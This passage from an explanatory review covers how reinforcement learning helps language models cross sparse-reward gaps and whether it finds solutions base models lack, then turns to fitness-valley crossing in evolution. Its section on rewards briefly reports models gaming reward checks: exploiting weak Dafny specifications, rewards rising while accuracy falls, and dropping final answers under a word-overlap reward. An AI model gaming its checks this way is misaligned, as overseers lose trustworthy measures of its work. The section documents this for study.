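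| Δ | 5 operations | 15 operations | 45 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.016 | 0.000015 | 0.00000000000001 |
| 0.90 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.0086 | 0.0064 |

For simplicity, the table uses the same Δ for all lengths. In the full theory, Δ is lower for longer problems because the model's attention has to pick from more operations.

At first, only the short problems give a usable gradient. Practice on them raises Δ, which makes longer problems learnable. Huang and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum, because it happens even when the training data mix all lengths at random. However, the factor 1 − Δ shrinks the short problems' contribution as the model masters them. If the next length becomes learnable before this contribution fades, progress continues smoothly. If the next length is much longer, the short problems have to raise Δ almost to 1 with an ever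 weaker gradient, and training stays on a plateau.

The theorem measures the plateau from the moment the model gets 99% of problems of one length right until it gets 1% right at the next. Let R be the ratio between the two lengths, and C a constant that is roughly the longest problem the model can learn without shorter ones. Leaving out a factor common to both cases, the plateau lasts

about d^(C − 1) steps if R is very large

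at most about d^(RC/(C + R) − 1) steps if R is moderate

For example, with d = 100 and C = 6, the formulas give 10¹⁰ for very large gaps, but at most 100 if each length is three times the previous one and at most 10 if it is twice the previous one. After the plateau, the model goes from 1% to 99% comparatively quickly.

The example only shows how strongly spacing can matter. In the theorem, a "very large" ratio is one that keeps growing as d grows, so the theorem can't be used to tell whether a ratio of 5 or 10 is too large for a real model. The theorem also assumes that the model already has all the basic skills and that hard problems differ from easy ones only in length.

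Huang and colleagues tested the idea on multiplication, where the number of digits sets the difficulty. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on a single length, it exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 steps for three or four digits but stayed at zero for 1,000 steps with five. They then compared closely spaced mixtures, such as every length from three to nine digits, with widely spaced ones, such as three, six and nine. In the closely spaced mixtures, accuracy on each length began to rise soon after accuracy on the previous one did. In the widely spaced mixtures, accuracy on the next length had a long plateau, and accuracy on the hardest stayed at zero throughout. Nine-digit problems made up a third of the widely spaced mixture and only a seventh of the other, so a shortage of hard problems can't explain the difference.

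These runs support the claim that close spacing helps, but accuracy on the hardest problems never rose, so they do not confirm that a jump eventually follows a wide gap.

### Worked examples, hints and past successes

Another option is to keep the same tasks but change the prompt to make success more likely. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) started by adding two solved problems before half the training prompts, then steadily reduced this share to zero, so that by the end the model had to work without examples.

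Examples could greatly shorten the wait for a first success. If they raised the chance of success from one in a million to one in a thousand per attempt, and half of the 768 attempts in each step had them, the average wait would fall from about 1,300 steps to about three.

The method beat plain GRPO by 1.3 to 22.3 percentage points in all ten comparisons, which covered five kinds of puzzle and two 3-billion-parameter models. It also helped a 7-billion-parameter model write programs in Q, a language for financial databases that is rare in training data. After training with plain GRPO, 89% of the model's programs were valid Q code, but only 5.0% solved the problem. With examples during training, the share of valid programs fell to 81%, but the share that solved the problem rose to 26.3%.

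The results were less consistent with RLOO, another training method that compares attempts within a group. Success on a word-sorting task rose from 20% to 67%, but it fell from 8.7% to 1.7% on a matrix task and slightly on a pattern puzzle. Agashe and colleagues suspect that the chosen examples did not suit the two tasks where success fell. In their test on the pattern puzzle with GRPO, training worked best when half the prompts initially included examples. With too few examples, the model had little help finding solutions, and with too many it explored less on its own.

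Most of these models could already solve a few problems before training, so the experiments mainly show faster learning from a low success rate. The Q model is closest to a true zero, at 0.0% solved without examples and 0.4% with them, but the latter would still mean about three successes in 768 attempts.

A hint gives more help than an example because it is the start of a solution to the problem the model has to solve. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model has a one in four chance of getting each one right, so its chance of a complete solution is about one in a million. If the prompt contains the first six steps, the chance of finishing correctly is 1 in 256, or about three successes per training step. Huang and colleagues mention two methods that use such hints, POPE and PrefixRL, but did not test them. The papers that introduced these methods report that training with hints also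 improves performance on problems without hints, even though the reward trains only the steps the model writes itself and not the opening steps it is given.

Experience replay stores successful attempts and reuses them. In one run, Sun and colleagues added up to three recent successes whenever the same puzzle came up again. The sharp rise came earlier, but the model then improved more slowly than in the ordinary run, probably because the stored attempts no longer matched what it would now write. Showing the model its failed tests and letting it continue also made the rise come earlier, but training became less stable and the model often kept its wrong answer. Replay can shorten the plateau once the model has had a few successes, but it can't help before the first one because there is nothing to store.

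### Rewards for the wrong thing

Changing the reward also changes what the model learns to do. Jayadas and colleagues compared three rewards for a model with 0.8 billion parameters that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The first gave credit only for an exact match with the reference answer, the second gave partial credit for shared words, and the third added a minimum reward of 0.1 for a wrong answer in the correct format.

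After up to 180 training steps, the models trained with partial credit gave exact matches on about 31% of test questions, compared with 27% for the model trained on exact matches alone and 9% for the untrained model. The exact-match reward came last with all three random seeds. If the rewards were equally good, the chance of this would be 1 in 27 for a reward chosen in advance, and 1 in 9 for any of the rewards. With longer training, the exact-match reward came last with only two of the three seeds. The evidence therefore weakly favours partial credit for this small model.

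Rewarding shared words can reinforce wrong answers. If the correct answer is "Marie Curie", the answer "Pierre Curie" has half of its words right and receives a reward of 0.5. In a group where the other four attempts score zero, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2 and makes that wrong answer more likely. The minimum reward for correct formatting has a similar weakness. With one seed, it produced the highest training reward of the three schemes but the lowest rate of exact matches during training. Jayadas and colleagues cite a study of larger models in which a reward for shared words led the model to stop giving final answers.

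A strict check can also reward the wrong thing if it tests too little. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes training models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose software proves that a program meets a written specification. The reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but partly because the models exploited weak specifications. For example, a specification for sorting that only requires an ordered list would accept a program that always returns an empty one. After removing tasks with weak specifications and letting the model revise its programs with feedback from the checker, Tan measured a rise from 9.7% to 31.1%.

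The reward curve alone does not show this problem. Verma describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Testing on separate problems with a strict, independent check can show whether accuracy is rising with the reward. Switching from partial to full credit, as Sun and colleagues did, removes the reward for partly correct answers, but a check that accepts wrong answers will still reward them.

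## Whether reinforcement learning finds solutions the base model lacks

A model that learns to solve a task it used to fail may have learned something new, or it may have become more likely to give answers it could already produce occasionally. If reinforcement learning only makes rare successes common, the base model limits how far training can go, and crossing wider gaps requires better pre-training or outside help. If it also finds new solutions, longer training could keep extending what a model can do.

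### Base models catch up over many attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on verifiable rewards. It tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on six mathematics benchmarks, and other models on programming and image-based problems. Each model had up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

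The trained models scored higher on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and followed its results on 821 others.

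| Training steps | Solved on the first attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The scores in the two columns can move in opposite directions because training concentrates a model's attempts. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems on a single attempt. Training raises the chance to 80% on half of them and lowers it to 0.01% on the rest. The average first-attempt score rises from 2% to 40%, but with 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves about 99 problems and the trained model solves about 51.

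Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model solved. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, a trained model solved one that its base model did not and missed four that its base model solved.

Some of the base models' lead in mathematics may come from lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time, and a model that gives more varied answers is more likely to hit the right one by chance. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. The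 programming results showed the same pattern as the mathematics, and programs rarely pass a full test suite by luck.

The training data were also narrow. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps cover the 2,000 problems about 29 times. This repetition may have led the model to rely on a few approaches.

### Why "cannot solve" needs a budget

It is tempting to define a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it can solve at least once in unlimited attempts. This definition fails because of how language models choose tokens. The model gives every possible token a score z and converts the scores into probabilities:

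P(token i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here T is the sampling temperature. An exponential is never zero, so every token, and therefore every finite answer, has a nonzero probability. A correct 500-token proof in which each token has a probability of one half would come up about once in 10¹⁵⁰ attempts. Under this definition, that problem is solvable, and so is nearly every other problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, and they base their argument on the base models' success within realistic numbers of attempts.

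In practice, the sampling software can reduce a token's probability to zero. Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and kept only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. If the network gives one token a 90% chance and another 1%, the lower temperature raises the first token's share above 95%, so the software never picks the second. The test then can't produce any answer that needs the second token. The paper's training runs sampled at a temperature of 1.0, so training could explore answers that the test excluded.

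Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, give a more usable definition. Let s be the chance that one attempt at a problem is correct under stated sampling settings. The problem is accessible if s exceeds a chosen threshold. The chance of seeing at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − s)^n

A problem with no observed successes may still have a substantial s. The next table gives the highest value of s consistent with complete failure, at 95% confidence.

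| Failed attempts at one problem | Success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 64 | 1 in 22 |
| 256 | 1 in 86 |
| 1,024 | 1 in 342 |
| 8,192 | 1 in 2,735 |

Chance also affects which problems each model solves. If the base and trained models both have a success rate s of exactly 1/n per attempt on a problem, each has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in n attempts. Only the trained model succeeds in about 23% of cases, and only the base model in another 23%, even though they are equally good. A few newly solved problems are therefore weak evidence that the trained model is better, unless they clearly outnumber the newly lost ones.

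### Prolonged training

The best-known positive claim comes from ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu and colleagues at Nvidia. According to Wu and colleagues, ProRL claims that reinforcement learning can substantially extend a model's reasoning in areas where the base model had little training, and that Yue's pattern appears only in areas where the base model was already strong.

A related Nvidia report, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), describes such a run. It started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on the written reasoning of a much larger one. Training used about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Partly correct answers earned partial credit in programming and puzzles. When progress stalled or scores fell, the developers reset the optimizer and the reference copy that keeps the model close to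 its earlier behaviour. The run took about 16,000 GPU hours, or three weeks on 32 chips. First-attempt scores rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

First-attempt scores do not settle the dispute, so Wu and colleagues gave the ProRL models and several others 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per problem, depending on the benchmark. The table gives the number of problems in each group.

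| Trained model | Solved by both | Only after training | Only before training | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, second version (1.5 billion) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (7 billion) | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7 billion) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (14 billion) | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14 billion) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

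Losses exceed gains in every row. ProRL had 48 gains and 175 losses, a split far too uneven to be chance. The Phi model had 16 gains and 23 losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. After training, ProRL no longer solved 6.8% of the problems its base model had solved, compared with about 0.9% for both 14-billion-parameter models. The models' training also differed, so size may not be the reason.

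Many of the large gains on logic puzzles were in reliability. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of problems on the first attempt and the base model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% on the first attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model reached 40% and ProRL only 30%.

Three tasks support the positive claim: a pattern puzzle on a row of digits, a box-moving task called boxnet, and a version of graph colouring with 20 points. On these, the first version of ProRL scored higher than the base model at every number of attempts tested. The base model's score was still rising with more attempts, so it did find solutions, but rarely.

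Part of the original gap also came from formatting. ProRL had been trained on these kinds of puzzles and had learned the answer format the checker required, whereas the base model often wrote a fraction or a list in another form. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and accepted more formats, so their comparison is fairer to the base model than the original.

Wu and colleagues suggest that training may also have made the model better at combining steps it could already do separately. On a 20-step puzzle, raising the success rate per step from 70% to 95% raises the chance of solving the whole puzzle from about 1 in 1,250 to more than 1 in 3. At the lower rate, 256 attempts would usually all fail, so the model would have seemed unable to solve the puzzle before training, even though no single step is new.

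### Agents that search

In mathematics, a model can make repeated attempts but gets no outside information between them. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined models that can look things up. It measured pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of interaction with a tool. Varying k and T separates the benefit of more attempts from the benefit of longer ones.

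They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions, using a tool that searched ten paragraphs per question. Half needed two independent searches. The other half, called bridge questions, needed a first search to find out what to look for in the second, such as identifying a film's director before looking up the director's nationality. The tests used 100 new questions of each kind and 100 mathematics problems without the tool. The next table gives the results for 64 attempts of up to five rounds.

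| Test | Solved before training | Solved after training | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On bridge questions, the trained model's lead grew with the number of attempts, whereas it shrank in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training with tools can extend what a model can do, especially on tasks where one step depends on the previous one.

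The numbers are small. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split of five to one or better in favour of training would happen 11% of the time. Pooling both kinds of search question gives ten to two, and a split at least that favourable would happen about 2% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that training helped with search. It does not show that dependent steps were the reason, because the gains were identical on the two kinds of question.

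The boundary is also weak because Zhai and colleagues define it by unlimited attempts but measure it with 64. A question that the base model never solved in 64 attempts could still have a success rate of several per cent. Answers were also marked correct only if they matched the reference wording after light clean-up, so the model may have got more questions right after training because it had learned to phrase its answers as expected.

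In a second comparison, Zhai and colleagues trained another copy of the model to imitate 200 scripted solutions to the same training questions. The copy trained by reinforcement learning solved nine bridge questions that the imitating copy missed, while the imitating copy solved one that the other missed. The imitating copy scored 73, below the base model's 77. Seeing the training questions was therefore not enough to improve performance. The scripts may have been poor examples of how to search, so the result does not show that imitation is worse in general.

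### Help from a teacher

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same mathematics problems in two ways, by imitation of written solutions and by reinforcement learning. Imitation raised the share of Minerva problems the model solved within 256 attempts from 63.2% to 66.9%. Reinforcement learning lowered it to 55.2%, although it produced a higher first-attempt score than imitation did. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts. When every attempt fails, reinforcement learning has no successful examples to learn from, but a teacher can supply them.

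Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined the two approaches in three rounds. Each round had the following steps:

1. The model attempts every training problem up to 256 times, which sorts the problems by how soon a correct answer appears.
2. A teacher writes solutions to ten problems that the model solves only after many attempts and ten that lie just beyond its reach. The model imitates these solutions.
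3. GRPO trains the model on a range of problems chosen to include both some it can solve and some near its limit.

Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

The tests were AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, a set of 500 problems. If the three tests are weighted equally and the MATH500 score did not change, solving four or five more problems on each AIME paper would account for the whole gain. The result still runs in the opposite direction to what Yue and colleagues saw, and the teacher supplied solutions to only 20 problems per round. But the gain does not come from reinforcement learning alone, and comparing the full method with ordinary training cannot show how much of the gain the teacher's solutions would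 have produced by themselves.

### A few different choices

Comparing models token by token can show what training changed. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied Qwen3-4B-Base and a version trained with GRPO on 120 AIME problems. Training raised the first-attempt score from 10.0% to 19.3%.

In one experiment, the base model wrote each answer, but wherever the two models' first choices of token differed, the trained model's choice was used. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised the score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the trained model's gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain.

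Making the base model choose its most likely answers more often did not help on these problems. Inserting the base model's most likely choice at the points of disagreement, after the same opening word, gave only 14.7%. So training had changed which options the model ranked highest in some cases, as well as making it choose its top option more often.

These choices need not be strictly new, because the base model gives each of them some probability. But it can still be very unlikely to make all the choices a solution needs. An average answer had about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is roughly 250 replacements. If an answer needed all of them and the base model made each with a probability of one half, it would make them all about once in 10⁷⁵ attempts. Probably far fewer matter, but nobody has counted how many.

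The mixed method also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Accuracy can therefore improve with less loss of variety than in ordinary training. The mixed method runs both models at every token, so the same number of attempts does not use the same amount of computation.

### The 29 newly solved problems

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for changes inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can try to label. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, brief training mainly strengthened features tied to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the marks around a final answer.

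Adding those features to the untrained model raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2% when an answer had to be correct and in the right format. The trained model scored 17.5%. Accuracy changed much less when format did not count. But another 2,000 training steps raised that more lenient score from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training also improved the reasoning.

Du and colleagues took 29 word problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training but solved after it. When they sampled the original model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once.

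This result is weaker than it sounds because of how the problems were chosen. A problem qualified if the untrained model's single most likely answer was wrong, even if the model often solved it when sampled. When sampled, the model was right on 23.5% of first attempts and solved 78% of the problems within eight. The test confirms that training made existing successes more reliable on fairly easy problems, but it includes no problem that was clearly out of reach.

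Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, also found that GRPO changed relatively little inside small models. It activated relatively few new attention heads and mostly reused existing ones, while training the models to imitate written solutions added many. This fits the view that the two methods do different things, although a small change in a network can greatly affect a long answer.

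### What separates the positive results from the negative ones

Longer training is not enough to find solutions the base model lacks. In the experiment by Yue and colleagues, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts kept falling as training went on. Wu and colleagues saw the same decline on a set of olympiad problems, from 88.0% to 79.7% over 300 steps. ProRL trained for much longer on more varied problems, and its model still lost the ability to solve more problems than it gained.

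Task novelty has better support, mainly from Sun and colleagues' experiment with an invented programming language, where a model went from no successes in 128 tries to solving every test puzzle. A base model has seen a great deal of school and competition mathematics in pre-training, which leaves less for reinforcement learning to discover. ProRL's counts of newly solved problems, however, give no sign that unfamiliar subjects benefit more. After training, the model solved 39 of the 705 problems the base model had left unsolved outside mathematics (5.5%) and 9 of the 136 within it (6.6%).

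The same figures weaken the case that partial credit explains ProRL's new solutions, since the programming and puzzle tasks gave partial credit but the mathematics tasks didn't. These groups of tasks also differ in other ways, including the number of attempts allowed, so comparing them is a poor test of either explanation. The best evidence for partial credit is still the programming puzzles, where training with the strict reward alone made no progress.

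Tools change the problem because a search can bring in information the model lacks. The small gains in the study by Zhai and colleagues are consistent with this, but their test should be repeated with more questions and thousands of attempts before anyone treats tool use as the deciding factor.

Most of these results are compatible once we account for how many attempts the model gets at each problem. Reinforcement learning raises the chance of success on some problems and lowers it on others. The gains usually outweigh the losses when the model gets one attempt, but often not when it gets hundreds or thousands, unless the training includes new information or a reward that guides the model through steps it rarely combines.

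### Small open models and frontier systems

All these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most used 8 billion or fewer. Their percentages can't be assumed to hold for the largest commercial systems, which may differ in their base models, training data and tools. The losses were smaller at 14 billion parameters, so the narrowing may depend on the model or the training recipe.

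The argument about budgets applies to models of any size because it follows from how they sample tokens. Models of any size also get no reward signal when every attempt in a group receives the same score. Neither fact sets a fixed ceiling for reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues point out that systems such as AlphaGo Zero learned Go from scratch and kept improving, with no pretrained model to limit them. They attribute the difference from language models partly to the vastly larger number of possible outputs in language, where a model that strays far from its pretraining mostly produces nonsense.

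A direct test on a frontier system would need access to the model before and after reinforcement learning, new problems, and a checker that rejects lucky guesses. It would also take a lot of compute. To make 8,192 attempts at each of the 1,547 mathematics problems that Wu and colleagues used, at about 10,000 tokens per answer, one model would have to generate roughly 130 billion tokens.

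## How an evolving population crosses a fitness valley

Natural selection spreads a mutation only if its carriers leave more offspring. It can't favour the first half of a useful combination of mutations when that half is harmful or useless by itself. A fitness valley is the set of less fit genotypes between a population's current genotype and a fitter one.

*How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?* describes a simple case of two amino acids that touch each other inside a protein. Changing either one alone lowers fitness, but changing both together does no harm. Van Egeren, Madsen and Michor (2018), in *Fitness variation in isogenic populations leads to a novel evolutionary mechanism*, write that valleys also occur when cells on the way to cancer lose one of two working copies of a protective gene, when bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, and when influenza and HIV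 escape the immune system.

### Wright's landscape

The American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape in 1932. In his picture, selection moves a population uphill until it reaches a peak, where every available mutation lowers fitness. A higher peak may be nearby, but selection keeps returning the population to the peak it is on.

Wright's solution relied on genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene variant is. Drift happens because some individuals leave more offspring than others by luck, and it is strongest in small populations. He suggested that a species consists of many small, partly isolated groups and that evolution goes through three phases, which he called the shifting balance:

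1. Drift carries one group off its peak and into a valley.
2. Selection moves that group up a higher peak.
3. The group grows and sends out migrants, who spread the better combination to the others.

Coyne, Barton and Turelli published the best-known critique in 1997. Drift works best in the first phase when groups exchange few migrants, but the new combination spreads best in the third phase when they exchange many. Migrants also breed with residents, which breaks up the combination. Coyne and colleagues found some evidence for the separate phases but few observations that the whole process explains better than ordinary selection in large populations.

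### Two routes through the valley

Later theoretical work confirmed that a whole population can drift into a valley, and identified a second way to cross, in which nearly all of the population stays on the peak.

On the first route, the harmful mutation takes over the entire population by luck, and the second mutation then arises and spreads. Biologists call this sequential fixation. In a population of N individuals, a single mutant with a fitness disadvantage of δ takes over with probability

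(e^δ − 1) / (e^(Nδ) − 1)

If δ is 1%, this probability is about 0.6% in a population of 100 but only one in two million in a population of 1,000.

The second route is stochastic tunnelling, which Iwasa, Michor and Nowak modelled in *Stochastic tunnels in evolutionary dynamics* (2004) to understand how cancers begin. Harmful mutants keep appearing, and their lines usually die out within a few generations. Occasionally, a descendant acquires the second mutation before its line dies out. This double mutant is fitter than the rest of the population, and its descendants can take over even though the harmful intermediate was never common.

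### The tunnelling rate

For a valley with one harmful intermediate, Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, derive the chance per generation that a successful crossing begins:

rate ≈ N μ₀ · (μ₁ s / δ)

Here μ₀ is the chance per generation that an individual on the peak acquires the first mutation, and μ₁ is the chance that a carrier acquires the second. The double mutant has a fitness advantage of s over the original type.

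In a population of one million with mutation rates of one in a million, δ = 0.01 and s = 0.05, one new harmful mutant appears per generation. Its line contains about 1/δ = 100 individuals in total across all generations before it dies out. Each has a one in a million chance of acquiring the second mutation, so a double mutant appears about once in 10,000 generations. Most double mutants die out by chance while still rare. About 5% survive, so the average wait for one that does is 200,000 generations.

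The formula holds under three conditions, all of which this example meets:

- The intermediate must be clearly harmful, with δ well above 2√(μ₁s), or about 0.0004 here. Below that, it behaves as if it were neutral.
- The population must be larger than about (1/δ) · ln(1 + δ²/(μ₁s)), or 760 individuals here. In smaller populations, sequential fixation is faster.
- The population must be smaller than δ/(μ₀μ₁), or 10 billion here. Above that, double mutants appear every generation and the wait is very short.

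Weissman and colleagues also assume that individuals reproduce asexually and acquire the mutations in a fixed order. Their result agrees with the earlier one by Iwasa and colleagues. However, *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (Ochs and Desai, 2015) uses a rate twice as high, which gives 100,000 generations. The rates differ because Ochs and Desai's model replaces the whole population at once in every generation, which makes a new beneficial mutant twice as likely to survive the early period when chance could eliminate it. The figure of 200,000 is therefore accurate only to within a factor of about two, even if all the inputs are exact.

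Waits also vary widely around the average. Bovier, Coquille and Smadi (2018), in *Crossing a fitness valley as a metastable transition*, proved for a related model that the crossing time follows an exponential distribution when mutations are rare enough. In the example, a population that has not crossed after 200,000 generations will therefore take another 200,000 on average.

### Why medium-sized populations wait longest

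The next table keeps the mutation rates and fitness values of the example and changes only the population size.

| Population size | Main route | Average wait in generations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Sequential fixation | 1.9 million |
| 1,000 | Tunnelling | 180 million |
| 10,000 | Tunnelling | 20 million |
| 1,000,000 | Tunnelling | 200,000 |
| 100,000,000 | Tunnelling | 2,000 |

A population of 100 crosses the valley about a hundred times sooner than one of 1,000. In the larger population, selection is strong enough to keep the harmful mutation from taking over, but there are too few individuals for tunnelling to happen often.

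Wright's proposal was attractive because dividing a population into small groups can make the first crossing much faster. By the same formulas, if a million individuals live in 10,000 isolated groups of 100, the first group reaches the higher peak after about 7,000 generations, compared with 200,000 for an undivided population of the same size. The calculation covers only Wright's first two phases and leaves out migration, so it doesn't answer the objection that the new combination may fail to spread.

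Differences between genetically identical individuals can also help small populations cross a valley. Van Egeren and colleagues simulated populations of 100 cells in which some cells divided faster than others for reasons unrelated to their genes. The populations crossed valleys faster when these differences lasted for many generations. A harmful mutation sometimes arose in an unusually fast-dividing cell, and that cell's descendants inherited enough of its speed to take over the population.

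Sexual reproduction can help by bringing together two mutations from different parents, or hinder by separating them again. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, found that a low rate of recombination, the reshuffling of genes between parents, can shorten the wait by up to several orders of magnitude. Recombination starts to slow the crossing once its rate between the two genes exceeds roughly the advantage s. If recombination is frequent and each mutation alone is clearly harmful, the wait grows exponentially with population size, so a large population effectively never crosses.

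### Width and depth

In the tunnelling formula, doubling the harm δ only doubles the wait. Adding another harmful intermediate lengthens the wait far more, because it multiplies the rate by a further μ/δ, which is one in 10,000 in the example. The table gives average waits for a population of one million.

| Harm of each intermediate (δ) | One intermediate | Two intermediates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100,000 | 500 million |
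| 1% | 200,000 | 2 billion |
| 2% | 400,000 | 8 billion |
| 10% | 2 million | 200 billion |

A population therefore crosses a valley with one intermediate that lowers fitness by 10% about a thousand times faster than a valley with two intermediates that each lower it by 1%. If the mutations can occur in any order, the wait is shorter by a factor of two with one intermediate and by a factor of six with two, which is small compared with the thousandfold difference.

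Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield (1999), in *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics*, reached the same conclusion with a different model. Each genotype is a string of zeros and ones. One string is the peak, another is the portal to higher fitness, and all the rest have the same low fitness. The width w is the number of mutations between peak and portal, and σ is the fitness of the peak divided by that of the valley. The average wait is roughly proportional to

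(1 / (w! N μ)) · (ln σ / μ)^(w − 1)

The wait to cross a valley grows almost exponentially with the valley's width, but only as a power of the logarithm of its depth. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield compared a more exact version of their theory with simulations, averaging 250 runs for each setting. The two agreed closely unless the valley was very shallow. The simulated genomes were short, with 7 or 10 sites in the detailed runs.

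Biologists had often borrowed a formula from physics for how long a particle takes to escape over a barrier. In that formula, the wait grows exponentially with the barrier's height but hardly depends on its width, because a particle that has reached the top easily crosses a flat stretch. In evolution, a single mutation can lower an organism's fitness by any amount. The difficulty is surviving at low fitness while the individuals on the peak reproduce faster, and a lineage must survive longer to cross a wider valley.

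A deeper valley can delay the crossing only up to a limit. Even if carriers of the first mutation leave no offspring, an individual can still acquire both mutations in the same generation. In the example, this would take about 20 million generations on average, regardless of the intermediate's fitness.

The particle formula applies in a narrow range of conditions, where selection is barely strong enough to hold the population on its peak. The wait to cross the valley then depends on the time until all the individuals on the peak disappear by chance, which grows exponentially with population size.

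### Neutral networks

Many mutations don't affect fitness. A neutral network is a set of genotypes with equal fitness, connected by single mutations. A population can drift through such a network, changing its genotypes but not its fitness, until an individual reaches a genotype that is a single mutation away from a fitter one.

Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield call the obstacle in this case an entropy barrier, because the population has to search a large space with few exits. They conclude that populations generally cross such barriers orders of magnitude faster than they cross fitness valleys. The formulas of Weissman and colleagues also predict faster crossing. If the intermediates in the example are neutral instead of having a 1% fitness disadvantage, the wait falls from 200,000 to about 6,000 generations with one intermediate, and from 2 billion to about 80,000 with two.

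The gain is so large because a neutral line of descent occasionally grows to thousands of individuals before it dies out, and each of them can acquire the next mutation. A harmful line rarely exceeds about 1/δ individuals. A second neutral step therefore makes each initial mutant only about 15 times less likely to succeed, whereas a second harmful step makes it 10,000 times less likely.

A neutral network can still take a long time to search. With 20 sites that can each be in two states, it may contain about a million genotypes, of which perhaps only one leads to higher fitness. The comparison above assumes a single path in a known direction, so it gives the time per step but little indication of how long a population wanders in a large network.

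A fitness valley can also turn into an entropy barrier. If the peak has only a small advantage, mutations remove individuals from it faster than selection replaces them. One of van Nimwegen and Crutchfield's settings had 250 individuals, ten sites and a mutation rate of 0.5% per site. When the peak was less than about 6% fitter than the valley, the population lost the peak and spread through the valley as if all genotypes were equally fit.

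### When an easier improvement is available

The cases so far assume that a population can advance only by crossing the valley. Ochs and Desai studied populations that can instead acquire a single beneficial mutation leading to a lower peak. In their model, the two routes are mutually exclusive, so the population ends up at the peak whose genotype spreads first.

Suppose the easy mutation raises fitness by 1%, while the route through the valley first lowers fitness to 1% below the starting level and then raises it to 5% above. If all mutations are equally frequent, the formulas give a population of 100 about a 10% chance of crossing the valley, because drift can carry it along either route. A population of 10,000 crosses the valley only about once in 2,000 cases, because selection prevents the harmful mutation from taking over and the easy mutation usually spreads long before tunnelling succeeds.

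The chance of reaching the higher peak rises again in very large populations, because many double mutants can arise while the easy mutation is still spreading. The double mutants are fitter, so they can overtake it. A population that fails to reach a high peak may have found a lower one first, which is a different problem from crossing the valley slowly.

### Digital organisms

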